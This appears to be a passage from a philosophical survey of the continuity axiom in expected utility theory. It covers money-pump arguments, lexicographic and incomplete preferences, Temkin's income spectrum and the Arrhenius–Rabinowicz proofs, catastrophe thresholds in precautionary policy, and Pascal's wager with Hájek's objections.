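Defenders of continuity need an argument that refusing the gamble is itself irrational. One candidate resembles the money pump for transitivity. Let A now be a good life with an extra £100, and A⁻ the same life with an extra £90. The person prefers A⁻ to B, and B to every gamble between A and death, so by transitivity they prefer A⁻ to every such gamble. If they hold a ticket that gives A with probability 1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and death otherwise, they will pay £10 to exchange it for A. They will pay this however small the risk is, so a trader can collect £10 for a change that will almost certainly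 make no difference.

Unlike the victim of an ordinary money pump, this person gets something for the £10, the removal of a risk of death. The argument therefore needs a stronger principle, which forbids paying a fixed amount for a change when the chance that it matters can be arbitrarily small. Without that principle, some people who violate continuity are safe from exploitation. For example, someone who first minimises the chance of the worst outcome, then the chance of the second worst, and so on, satisfies the other three axioms, and no series of trades can bring them a sure loss.

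The argument also assumes completeness, transitivity and independence. It assumes that A minus some small fee is still better than B, and that the person could face such an offer. Finally, it assumes that preferences are irrational if they would lead to exploitation in a possible case, even one that never arises.

The person might answer that death is infinitely worse than losing £10, so the payment is sensible. But then they should be willing to pay any finite amount, including everything they own, to remove a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ risk of death. This follows if the difference really is infinite, though it looks fanatical. So the argument is persuasive mainly to people who already deny that any outcome is infinitely worse than another, and the person who refuses the gamble may not be one of them.

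### Ranking by a list of numbers

Preferences that violate continuity can still follow expected utility if each outcome is given an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that this is possible for any preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the theorem for lists of finite length, which are long enough whenever there are finitely many outcomes.

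To compare two lotteries, the person compares the expected values of the first number. If these are equal, they compare the expected values of the second number, and so on down the list. This order is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. In *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, Blume defines one list as greater than another if its number is larger at the first position where the two lists differ.

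In the example with the extra dollar, let the first number be 1 for being alive and 0 for being dead, and let the second number record the dollar. The lists are (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 0) for C. The gamble (A, p, C) has the expected list (p, p). B's first number is 1, so B beats the gamble for every p below 1. At p = 1 the gamble is A, which beats B on the second number. These are the preferences of someone who wants the dollar but won't take any risk of death for it.

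*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the order of the numbers from the person's preferences by sorting the gaps between outcomes into classes. Roughly, two gaps belong to the same class if a chance of gaining one can make up for a risk of losing the other. For the person in the example, no chance of the dollar makes up for any risk of death, so the gap between A and B belongs to a lower class than the gap between B and C.

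Independence still rules out some ways of refusing risk, such as rejecting any option with a chance of death and treating all such options as equally bad. Someone with these preferences would refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, but if every option carried some risk, they would not care whether it was 1 per cent or 99 per cent. This violates independence, which requires a gamble between life and death to get better as the chance of life rises. A lexicographic ranking meets this requirement, since it places (0.99, 0.99) above (0.01, 0.01).

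The drawback is that the second number counts only when the first numbers are equal. Suppose a patient needs one of two operations. The first operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the patient and leaves survivors in constant pain. The second operation leaves survivors in good health, but its chance of killing the patient is higher by one in a trillion. Let the second number be 10 for life in pain, 90 for life in good health and 0 for death.

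| Operation | Chance of survival (expected first number) | Expected second number |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves constant pain | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| Restores good health | 0.998999999999 | about 89.91 |

The lexicographic ranking places the operation that leaves the patient in pain above the one that restores health, and would do so even if the second number for good health were a billion. Yet if all eight billion people alive chose the operation that restores health, the chance that the additional risk would kill even one of them would be less than 1 per cent.

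The second number would also hardly ever matter in practice, because any two real options, such as two routes to work, probably differ slightly in the chance of death. Someone who followed this ranking strictly would spend their life minimising that chance, and would consider money or pleasure only to break exact ties. Most people who refuse to risk death for a dollar do not want to live that way, and might well take a small risk to visit a dying parent.

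We can partly fix this by giving the first number more levels. If it is 2 for an exceptionally good life, 1 for an ordinary good life and 0 for death, the person will accept some risk of death for a chance of the exceptional life, but still none for a dollar. The levels have to be far apart, because if the first number measured length of life in seconds, one extra second would outweigh any amount of happiness. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that few of the things people care about come in such separate steps. Even when they do, a tiny change in probability can still change the expected value of the first number, so the patient choosing between the two operations would still choose the one that leaves constant pain.

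### When the person has no preference

The indifference probability can also be missing because the person has no preference to report. Suppose an operation would either cure a patient's serious illness (A) or kill them (C), and without it they would live with the illness (B). The patient refuses the operation if the chance of a cure is below 0.6 and accepts it if the chance is above 0.8. In between, they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. The standard gamble then gives B a utility interval from 0.6 to 0.8 rather than a single number.

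The patient's lack of preference is not indifference. If it were, raising the chance of a cure from 0.7 to 0.71 would make the patient prefer the operation, but the patient still has no preference. The width of the interval supports the same conclusion. If the patient found B exactly as good as the operation at both 0.65 and 0.75, the two versions of the operation would be equally good by transitivity, but the one with the higher chance of a cure is clearly better.

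The person who refuses to risk death for a dollar prefers B to the gamble at every p below 1, and would pay something to keep B. The patient has no preference at 0.7 and so has no such reason to pay.

The interval can be very wide when the possible gain is small. Suppose someone would refuse £5 if it came with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, would accept it if the risk were 1 in a billion, and has no preference at risks in between. If the £5 is worth one unit, their death could be anywhere from 999 to 999,999,999 units worse than their present life.

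The intervals for individual outcomes don't capture all of the patient's preferences. Suppose B⁺ is the same illness with slightly less pain, and its interval runs from 0.61 to 0.81. This overlaps with the interval for B, but the patient definitely prefers B⁺. We can represent this preference with a set of utility functions. One function gives B a utility of 0.6 and B⁺ 0.61, another gives them 0.7 and 0.71, and so on. The patient prefers one lottery to another when every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility, and has no preference when the functions rank the lotteries differently.

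Such a set does not always exist, even when the preferences satisfy independence. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) shows that the preferences must also satisfy *mixture continuity*. In this example, if B is at least as good as the gamble at a series of probabilities that approach some limit, B must also be at least as good as the gamble at the limit. The same must hold when the gamble is at least as good as B. This condition is also sufficient when the number of outcomes is finite or countable, but it may not be when there are uncountably many.

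The person who refuses every risk of death for a dollar violates mixture continuity. They prefer B to the gamble at p = 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but at the limit, p = 1, the gamble is A, which they prefer to B. Neither a single ordinary utility function nor a set of them can represent these preferences. A list of numbers compared lexicographically can, but it can't represent the patient's preferences, because a lexicographic ranking never leaves two lotteries unranked.

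### Incomplete preferences and independence

People can give up completeness but keep independence by using a set of utility functions. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that this can have a strange result. Lederman quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Lederman accepts that preferences may be incomplete and asks which other principles can still hold if they are.

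Under the principle of *Negative Dominance*, someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. This is plausible because they will end up with one of the outcomes, not the lottery itself. If preferences are complete, the principle follows from the uncontroversial rule that one lottery is at least as good as another if every outcome of the first is at least as good as every outcome of the second.

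Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. The example involves a shopper who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Let (4, −2) stand for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The shopper always prefers more of either fruit, but has no preference between keeping what they have, (0, 0), and either (4, −2) or (−2, 4). They are also neutral about fair bets on one kind of fruit, so an even chance of gaining or losing four apples is exactly as good as no bet. The proof goes as follows:

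1. By independence, tossing a coin to decide between a fair bet on four apples and a fair bet on four oranges is also as good as no bet. This lottery gives equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. Add four oranges to (−4, 0) and four apples to (0, −4). The outcomes are now (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4). By independence, the shopper prefers this lottery to (0, 0).
3. An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2), because only the number of oranges is uncertain. Similarly, an even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) is as good as (−2, 4).
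4. By independence again, the shopper must prefer an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) to (0, 0). But they prefer neither of these outcomes to (0, 0), so they violate Negative Dominance.

Lederman derives the conflict from assumptions weaker than risk neutrality, which allow the shopper to be averse to risk and to benefit less from each additional piece of fruit. The shopper may also have a preference about some trades, such as gaining a great many apples for one orange. The proof requires that some trades remain unsettled in both directions, apples for oranges and oranges for apples.

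A person with such preferences can keep independence and accept that they may prefer a lottery without preferring any of its outcomes to what they already have. One reason to accept this is that the lottery in the example gives the shopper one more apple and one more orange on average, which they would prefer to (0, 0) if it were certain. The alternative is to keep Negative Dominance and reject independence, and Lederman proves that a theory of this kind is consistent. But independence lets us replace a prize with an equally good gamble, so without it we could no longer use the standard gamble to work out the value of every other lottery.

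The patient with the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 might face this choice if they also had to weigh years of life against freedom from pain and could not decide for or against some trades. The interval alone does not create the choice.

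## From a large income to none in one-dollar steps

Someone who refuses to risk death for a dollar can say that death and a lost dollar are too different to trade off. In *Worries about Continuity, Expected Utility Theory, and Practical Reasoning* (2001), the philosopher Larry Temkin gave an example in which the best and worst outcomes differ only in amount. It is a list of yearly incomes that starts above a million dollars and falls one dollar at a time to zero.

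Temkin expected most people to make two judgements about this list. Whatever their income, they would risk losing a dollar if the chance of gaining one were high enough. But if they were well off, they would not risk losing everything for one more dollar, however small the risk.

Temkin called the willingness to bet a dollar against a dollar *continuity for easy cases*, a limited form of continuity. Under this condition, for any three consecutive incomes, there is some p strictly between 0 and 1 at which the middle income is as good as a gamble that gives the higher one with probability p and the lower one otherwise. Temkin argued that this condition, together with substitution of equivalents and transitivity, implies that a well-off person must accept some risk of losing everything to gain one more dollar, even though it seems much weaker than the full axiom because it compares only incomes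 within two dollars of each other.

### The flaw in Temkin's proof

Call the incomes o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on from the top, and let V stand for the value of an outcome. Temkin's proof writes the indifferences for o₂ and o₃ as equations:

V(o₂) = p·V(o₁) + (1 − p)·V(o₃)

V(o₃) = q·V(o₂) + (1 − q)·V(o₄)

Replacing V(o₃) in the equation for o₂ brings in o₄. Further replacements bring in lower and lower incomes, until the equation for o₂ includes an income of zero.

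Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that these equations assume what Temkin is trying to prove. They assume that real numbers represent the values of all outcomes and lotteries, and that a lottery's number is its expected value. Continuity then holds for any three outcomes, as in the case of death and the extra dollar, so the argument doesn't need the steps in between. Someone who refuses every risk of ruin for a dollar will therefore reject the equations.

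They also criticise Temkin's defence of substitution. Temkin suggested that substitution may seem as basic as a principle of logic, and compared it to swapping x and y in a formula when x = y. But x and y then name the same thing, whereas two equally good prizes are different things. Someone can therefore deny, without contradicting themselves, that swapping the prizes always leaves a lottery equally good.

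### A proof for five outcomes

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a proof that doesn't assign values to anything. It uses five outcomes, a to e, each better than the next. It assumes continuity for neighbouring outcomes, substitution of equivalents, and the transitivity of indifference (if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z).

1. By continuity for neighbours, there are probabilities p, p′ and p″, all strictly between 0 and 1, such that b ~ (a, p, c), c ~ (b, p′, d) and d ~ (c, p″, e).
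2. Replace d in the gamble (b, p′, d) with the equally good (c, p″, e). By substitution, (b, p′, d) ~ (b, p′, (c, p″, e)).
3. Since c ~ (b, p′, d), transitivity gives c ~ (b, p′, (c, p″, e)).
4. Now replace c in the gamble (a, p, c). By substitution, (a, p, c) ~ (a, p, (b, p′, (c, p″, e))).
5. Since b ~ (a, p, c), transitivity gives b ~ (a, p, (b, p′, (c, p″, e))).

The last lottery ends in e with probability (1 − p)(1 − p′)(1 − p″), which is greater than zero. The same reasoning works for a list of any length. The person with the second-highest income must therefore be indifferent between that income and a lottery that offers at most one extra dollar and could leave them with nothing.

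Suppose each step from a to e lowers the person's utility by the same amount, so that p, p′ and p″ are all 1/2. The lottery then gives a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/4, and c and e with probability 1/8 each.

This falls just short of continuity, which requires b to match a simple gamble between a and e. We can derive that match from the full independence axiom, which implies that if an outcome is as good as a mixture of itself and some other lottery, it is as good as that other lottery. Replacing d with its matching gamble in the gamble that matches c shows that c is as good as a 1/2 chance of b, a 1/4 chance of c and a 1/4 chance of e. Removing c and rescaling the rest gives c ~ (b, 2/3, e). Replacing c with this gamble in the gamble that matches b shows that b is as good as a 1/2 chance of a, a 1/3 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of e. Removing b and rescaling gives b ~ (a, 3/4,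 e).

The simple gamble has a 1/4 risk of e, twice that of the compound lottery, but also a higher chance of a. Its odds are those of a gambler who starts with three dollars and bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin, stopping on reaching four dollars or going broke. With a million equal steps instead of four, the risk of e is one in a million in the simple gamble and 1/2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹, less than one in 10³⁰¹⁰²⁹, in the compound lottery.

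A dollar probably matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the steps are unlikely to be equal in utility. If the person needs a chance p of gaining a dollar to risk losing one, whatever their income, each step down lowers their utility by p/(1 − p) times as much as the step above it. These ratios multiply over a long list.

| Chance of gaining a dollar that matches each income | Risk of the worst outcome in the simple gamble, 4 steps | Same risk, 1 million steps |
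|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.501 | 1 in 4.02 | less than 1 in 10¹⁷³⁹ |
| 0.51 | 1 in 4.25 | less than 1 in 10¹⁷³⁷⁵ |

So someone who is only slightly reluctant to bet a dollar against a dollar can't refuse every risk of ruin, but the only risks they have to accept may be extremely small.

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and a person's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (Bauch, 2024) proves that continuity then holds everywhere if the person is indifferent between enough different lotteries. With three outcomes, one pair is enough. The person who refuses every risk of death for a dollar violates continuity, so they can't be indifferent between any two different lotteries over the extra dollar, their present life and death.

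With five outcomes, the theorem requires three indifferences, none of which follows from the others. The three groups of neighbours in the proof supply exactly three. Someone who keeps the other axioms but refuses to risk ruin must reject at least one indifference between neighbours.

### Can small steps lead to disaster?

One can resist the proof by denying that a finite number of small steps can lead from a satisfactory outcome to a disastrous one. If the two outcomes are infinitely far apart in value, or differ on a consideration with lexical priority, some step must involve a radical loss, even if it looks small.

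This is hard to believe about income, because losing one particular dollar would have to be infinitely worse for someone than losing the dollar before it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider the reply that income is several things, since it pays for food, housing, entertainment and travel. But people trade these off against each other, even though some matter more than others. They conclude that sequences like Temkin's probably exist.

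### Giving up substitution

Substitution of equivalents is easier to question. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. If so, replacing one part with another that is equally good by itself may change the value of the whole. For example, a left shoe may be worth as much as a right shoe to someone who has neither, but not to someone who already has a left one.

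The usual reply is that lotteries aren't wholes of this kind. A person can have both shoes of a pair but wins only one of a lottery's prizes, so the prizes cannot affect each other's value. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that the *possibilities* of winning the different prizes exist together, and a person may care about how they combine.

They illustrate this with an example like Allais's. Someone who values safety may find $1,000 for certain exactly as good as a 90 per cent chance of $3,000. If a fair coin must also land heads for the person to get either prize, the choice is between a 50 per cent chance of $1,000 and a 45 per cent chance of $3,000. Neither option is safe any more, so the person may well prefer the chance of $3,000, although substitution requires them to be indifferent.

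Well-developed theories allow such preferences. Ozbek notes that some theories fit Allais's cases by replacing independence with *betweenness*, which requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them, or equal to both if they are equally good.

The example works because $3,000 is so much better than nothing. Step 4 of the five-outcome proof also replaces a sure outcome with a lottery whose prizes may be far apart, so someone who values safety could object. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give another version in which each outcome is replaced only by a gamble between its immediate neighbours. It starts with b ~ (a, p, c), replaces c with (b, p′, d), and then replaces d, inside the resulting lottery, with (c, p″, e). The final lottery is the same as before.

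In this version, each replacement on the income list swaps a sure income for a gamble between one dollar more and one dollar less, so concern for safety is a weak reason to object to it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz allow that even these replacements may be faulty in some less obvious way. There are also almost a million of them, so a tiny change in value at each could add up to a large one.

Giving up substitution isn't enough to avoid the conclusion anyway. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have another proof that doesn't use it. This proof extends continuity for easy cases to lotteries: whenever two slight steps down lead from x to y and from y to z, some p gives y ~ (x, p, z), even when z is itself a lottery. It also assumes that if something is slightly worse than x, anything equally good is slightly worse than x too. For five outcomes, the argument goes as follows:

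1. There is a gamble between c and e that is as good as d. Call it L. Since d is slightly worse than c, so is L.
2. By extended continuity, there is a gamble between b and L that is as good as c. Call it M. Since c is slightly worse than b, so is M.
3. By extended continuity again, there is a gamble between a and M that is as good as b. This gamble has some risk of ending in e.

The proof compares each outcome directly with a new gamble rather than replacing a prize inside a lottery, so the probabilities don't have to be the same as in the earlier proofs.

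On a long list, however, someone who refuses to risk ruin has a reason to doubt extended continuity, because near the top, the lottery that serves as M offers a high income but could also leave them with nothing. They can deny that such a lottery is ever only slightly worse than a high income. But then they must say at which income the reasoning first fails, even though each step changes the income by only one dollar.

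### Giving up transitivity

Temkin suggests rejecting transitivity, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call a desperate measure. The five-outcome proof needs only the transitivity of indifference, so someone could in principle reject that and keep transitivity for strict preferences. They would find b exactly as good as the gamble (a, p, c), and that gamble exactly as good as the compound lottery with a risk of e, but still prefer b to the compound lottery.

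This exposes them to a money pump. A trader could pay them a cent for each of the two exchanges and then, if they prefer b strongly enough, charge more than two cents to give b back. Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with money-pump arguments, so on this view the other ways out also expose them to money pumps.

Temkin has continued to question transitivity. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, at least half of his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good* concerns *spectrum arguments*, in which a series of apparent improvements leads to something worse than the starting point. Temkin says in the book that we might have to reject the transitivity of "better than", but he doesn't claim that we should. In a later article, he called for a serious rethinking of our understanding of the good, but admitted that "the way forward is murky, at best".

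In *Spectrum Arguments, Indeterminacy, and Value Superiority*, Andersson (2022) replies that rejecting one of the other assumptions in these arguments is at least as intuitive, because comparisons of value can be indeterminate. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz had reached a similar conclusion about the incomes.

### A boundary nobody can locate

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the mistake is continuity for easy cases, because somewhere on the list the incomes stop being satisfactory. Suppose $40,000 is the lowest income a person considers satisfactory. They might refuse to trade it for any gamble between $40,001 and $39,999, because losing would leave them with an unsatisfactory income. No probability of winning below 1 would then make the gamble as good as keeping $40,000, so continuity fails for these three incomes.

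The philosopher Peter Vallentyne objected that it seems irrational to attach so much importance to a boundary when the incomes on either side differ by a dollar. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that refusing to risk falling below this boundary is less compelling than refusing to risk disaster. But people judge outcomes as good or bad, satisfactory or unsatisfactory, as well as comparing them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz see nothing irrational in declining to risk a satisfactory life for a small gain.

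Few people could name the exact dollar at which an income stops being satisfactory, so it is indeterminate whether continuity holds for incomes in the unclear region. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz compare this to the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, because there is no particular grain whose removal clearly does so. But someone who applies this principle repeatedly must eventually call a single grain a heap.

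Continuity for easy cases may seem true for the same reason. It does not clearly fail at any particular income, but applying it a million times leads to a conclusion that many people reject. According to supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise. On that theory, continuity definitely fails somewhere on the list, though there is no particular place where it definitely fails. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz do not rely on any one theory of vagueness.

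This explains well why each small step is tempting. But a person who rejects continuity at the boundary and keeps the other axioms ends up with extreme preferences. Suppose they prefer a sure $40,000 to every gamble between $40,001 and $39,999, and continuity holds among incomes from $40,000 up. Then they must also prefer $40,000 to every gamble between a million dollars and $39,999. By continuity, we can replace the $40,001 in a refused gamble with an equally good gamble between a million dollars and $40,000. By independence, we can then remove the $40,000 from the resulting mixture, which leaves a gamble between a million dollars and $39,999 that is still worse than $40,000. The chance of a million in this gamble can be anything below 1, depending on the probabilities in the refused gamble. The person must therefore choose $40,000 over a gamble that gives $39,999 with a probability of one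 in a trillion and a million dollars otherwise.

Caring about a satisfactory life doesn't seem to require that. Someone who wants a more moderate view of the boundary has to give up independence as well.

### What counts as a small step

*Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom* (Jensen, 2012) proves a stronger result than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz do, but argues that it gives Temkin no real dilemma. The proof uses only the order of the outcomes, while Temkin appeals to intuitions about the size of gains and losses. Jensen argues that Temkin relies on two inconsistent conceptions of how value adds up. Taken separately, each conception makes one of the principles in the supposed conflict look implausible. The result is then merely a corollary of expected utility theory.

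This reply has force because a step can be "small" in two senses. If it is small because the person would accept some risk of losing it for another small gain, then losing a whole income is a million small losses. That is a large but finite loss, and refusing even a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ risk of it for a dollar is hard to defend. If the step is small only because it involves one dollar, the person might not risk it for another dollar, and continuity for easy cases needs a separate defence at each income. Temkin's two judgements seem compelling together only if "small" changes its meaning between them.

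Even if Jensen is right, the proof is useful to someone who has not noticed that the two judgements conflict. But like any corollary, it depends on its premises, and independence is the one critics most often reject.

### The argument without independence

Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) rejects independence but reaches much the same conclusion. Its argument concerns people who, when there is no risk, want as much as possible of something that can vary by small amounts. This might be their own lifetime income or, if they are social planners, everyone's welfare. Wanting as much as possible when there is no risk doesn't commit them to any particular attitude to risk.

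Stefánsson assumes *downward trade-off* instead of independence. Under this assumption, if the worse outcome of a two-outcome gamble becomes slightly worse, some higher chance of the better outcome exactly makes up for it. This seems hard to deny, because the added loss can be tiny and the chance can rise by whatever amount is needed.

With five outcomes, continuity for neighbours gives b ~ (a, q, c) for some q. By downward trade-off, this gamble is as good as one between a and d at some higher chance of a, which is as good as one between a and e at a still higher chance of a. By the transitivity of indifference, b is as good as a simple gamble between a and e. If the person follows expected utility and the steps are equal, the chance of the worse outcome is 1/2 when that outcome is c, 1/3 when it is d, and 1/4 when it is e. On Temkin's list, it would fall to one in a million after a million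 steps.

This covers gambles in which the best prize is only one step above the sure outcome. Stefánsson adds *upward trade-off*, which allows a slightly better prize to make up for some lower chance of winning it. Together with continuity for neighbours and the transitivity of indifference, the two trade-off principles imply the full continuity axiom.

Someone who wants to refuse the gamble can set a threshold below which outcomes count as catastrophic. Restricting continuity for neighbours to outcomes above the threshold isn't enough, because downward trade-off would still extend the chain of gambles below it. The person must also restrict downward trade-off so that it never replaces an acceptable outcome with a catastrophic one. The chain then stops at the threshold, and the person can refuse every risk of catastrophe for a small gain without violating the remaining principles.

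The person may still accept some risk of catastrophe for a large gain. Under Stefánsson's *distance continuity*, a gamble between a better outcome and a catastrophe can match a sure, acceptable outcome only if the better outcome is far enough above the sure one. Stefánsson's example has ten outcomes, O₁ to O₁₀, and only the worst, O₁, is catastrophic. The better outcome must be at least seven places above the sure one.

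Suppose the outcomes are yearly incomes of $0, $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $90,000. Someone on $10,000 would accept some risk of having nothing for a chance of $80,000 or $90,000. Someone on $20,000 would accept some risk for $90,000 but not for $80,000. Nobody on $30,000 or more would accept any risk of having nothing, whatever the prize.

The example shows that the principles are consistent, but it is an odd guide to choice. If the person on $20,000 rejects every gamble between $80,000 and nothing, they prefer a certain $20,000 to a gamble that pays $80,000 except for a one-in-a-trillion chance of leaving them with nothing. A shorter required distance would remove this case, but some prize would still be just large enough to justify some risk of catastrophe, while a slightly smaller prize would justify none.

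Some opponents of continuity would also reject distance continuity, because they think that for someone already well off, no gain is worth any risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson finds this too extreme.

### Thresholds in public policy

The same problem arises with some versions of the *precautionary principle*, under which governments should give priority to avoiding catastrophe even if that means giving up large benefits. Bartha and DesRoches (2021) modelled the principle with a lexicographic ranking that puts the chance of catastrophe first and ordinary gains and losses second. They argued that this could be a reasonable approximation when a decision is urgent and nobody can specify the probabilities or utilities precisely.

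The model needs a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. There may be a natural threshold for human extinction or the collapse of an ecosystem, but many harms come in degrees. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, gives the example of a government deciding whether to lock down the economy during an epidemic. The government counts it as a catastrophe if the number of patients in intensive care reaches a certain level, and its health experts agree that without a lockdown the number will stay at least one below that level. The government is about to decide that the economic benefit justifies avoiding a lockdown when the least reliable expert arrives and predicts one more patient. Under the model, if there is any chance that this expert is right, no economic benefit can now justify avoiding a lockdown, even though one more patient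 makes almost no difference to how bad the epidemic is for society.

Making the threshold vague leads to other problems. Suppose 1,000 patients is clearly not a catastrophe, 2,000 clearly is, and 1,500 is unclear. Three policies would lead to 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 patients, with larger economic benefits at each step. If the government gives priority to avoiding catastrophe only when one option is clearly catastrophic and the other clearly isn't, it will choose 1,500 patients over 1,000, and 2,000 over 1,500, for the economic benefits. But it will choose 1,000 over 2,000 to avoid a catastrophe, so its choices form a cycle. If it instead rules out any policy that loses to another, it rules out all three. Stefánsson argues that the lexicographic model must accept either that a single patient can make a decisive difference, that choices can form a cycle, or that sometimes no option is permissible.

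The government might also be unable to compare some economic benefits with some numbers of patients. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) examines whether rules for avoiding catastrophe are consistent with other principles of rational choice when some options cannot be compared.

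## Pascal's wager and infinite value

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that reason requires people to wager that God exists. Those who wager for God gain salvation if God exists, which Pascal called "an infinity of infinitely happy life", and lose at most something finite if God does not. Any chance that God exists, however small, therefore makes the wager worth taking. Pascal knew that people cannot believe at will, so wagering for God means living in a way that encourages belief.

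In modern terms, salvation has infinite utility and the other outcomes have finite utilities f₁, f₂ and f₃.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If the probability that God exists is q, wagering for God has expected utility q × ∞ + (1 − q) × f₁ = ∞. Wagering against God has expected utility q × f₂ + (1 − q) × f₃, which is finite.

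Pascal treats salvation as infinitely better than any other outcome, much as a person who refuses any risk of death for a dollar treats death as infinitely worse. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) shows which axioms fail when salvation has the utility ∞.

### A missing indifference and an extra one

Let S be salvation, B an ordinary good and C an ordinary loss, with utilities ∞, 1 and 0. Continuity requires some probability p at which B is exactly as good as a gamble that gives S with probability p and C otherwise. But the gamble's expected utility is ∞ at every p above 0, and 0 at p = 0. It is never 1, so no such p exists. The proof that one new outcome can always be added to a utility scale doesn't apply here, because it assigns the new outcome a real number and ∞ isn't one.

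Pascal could accept this. Someone who would give up any ordinary good for any chance of salvation has no indifference probability to report. The more serious fault is an indifference that such a person need not have:

1. A half chance of salvation, with C otherwise, has expected utility 0.5 × ∞ + 0.5 × 0 = ∞.
2. A one-in-a-million chance has expected utility 0.000001 × ∞ + 0.999999 × 0 = ∞. If expected utility ranks lotteries, then (S, 0.5, C) ~ (S, 0.000001, C).
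3. Let Z be the lottery that gives S with probability 0.000001/0.500001 and C otherwise. The half chance of salvation is the same as a 0.499999 chance of S and a 0.500001 chance of Z, because the total probability of S is then 0.499999 + 0.000001 = 0.5.
4. The one-in-a-million chance is the same as a 0.499999 chance of C and a 0.500001 chance of Z, because S then comes only from Z.
5. These two mixtures differ only in that the first has S where the second has C. Since S is better than C, independence makes the half chance strictly better, which contradicts step 2.

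Independence also fails when only the losing prize changes. The lotteries (S, 0.5, B) and (S, 0.5, C) both have infinite expected utility, so they tie even though B is better than C.

The philosopher Edward McClennen concluded that Pascal's argument undermines itself. The argument relies on maximising expected utility, but the theorem that justifies this rule derives it from the axioms, so it does not cover an infinite utility, which violates them.

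### Hájek's objection

Someone can accept all of Pascal's premises without accepting his conclusion. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, imagines a person who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of ∞ is ∞, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright. The same is true of wagering for God only if a particular lottery ticket wins. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, and so does someone who takes up devil worship to avoid belief. If God may exist and every act has some chance of leading to belief, every act has infinite expected utility, and the argument no longer favours wagering.

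Hájek developed points made by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff. Jeffrey had observed that an act with a 0.99 chance of heaven would tie with one with a 0.01 chance, although it seems clear that a person should strongly prefer the first.

One might reply that if the coin lands tails, Pascal's argument applies again and the person should now wager outright. Hájek answers that the person still has infinite expected utility whatever they do next. *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* grants that mixed strategies have the same expected utility as belief but denies that they let people avoid the wager. Since every act has the same expected utility, any such defence needs some other reason to prefer wagering.

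George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties between infinite expectations by choosing the act with the best chance of the prize. This ranks outright wagering above the coin toss. Hájek finds the principle plausible but points out that Pascal never used it. The principle also leaves (S, 0.5, B) and (S, 0.5, C) tied, because both give the same chance of salvation.

A better repair would give salvation a value that shrinks when multiplied by a probability below 1, so that a half chance of salvation is worth less than certain salvation. But Pascal also thought of salvation as the best possible thing, and wrote that "unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it". The symbol ∞ has this feature, since ∞ + 1 = ∞. Values that shrink when halved usually grow when something is added, which makes a reward better than salvation conceivable. Hájek's dilemma is that Pascal's argument is invalid if the value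 of salvation doesn't shrink, but salvation seems no longer to be unsurpassable if it does.

Hájek considers four replacements for ∞. One is a lexicographic list that puts salvation before earthly goods. Another is a very large finite number. Suppose the most sceptical person gives God's existence a probability of one in a million, and wagering lowers utility by one unit if God does not exist. The wager is then worth taking if salvation is more than 999,999 units better than what a non-believer gets if God exists. Both faults disappear because salvation now has a finite utility. Hájek notes the irony that a large enough finite reward makes the wager compulsory while an infinite one does not. But someone who gave God's existence a lower probability could still refuse.

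A third replacement is the long-run average utility per day. If salvation yields one unit of utility a day forever, it averages 1, while a finite earthly life followed by nothing averages 0. A probability q of salvation is then worth q. But B and C both average 0, so this measure suits only someone who is indifferent between them. The fourth replacement is an infinite surreal number.

### Bartha's relative utilities

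Bartha keeps ∞ but uses it only to compare outcomes with each other. In the ordinary theory, the utility of B relative to A, measured from a worse outcome C, is

U(B, A; C) = [u(B) − u(C)] / [u(A) − u(C)].

With the original utilities of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, this ratio is 0.9, which is also B's indifference probability.

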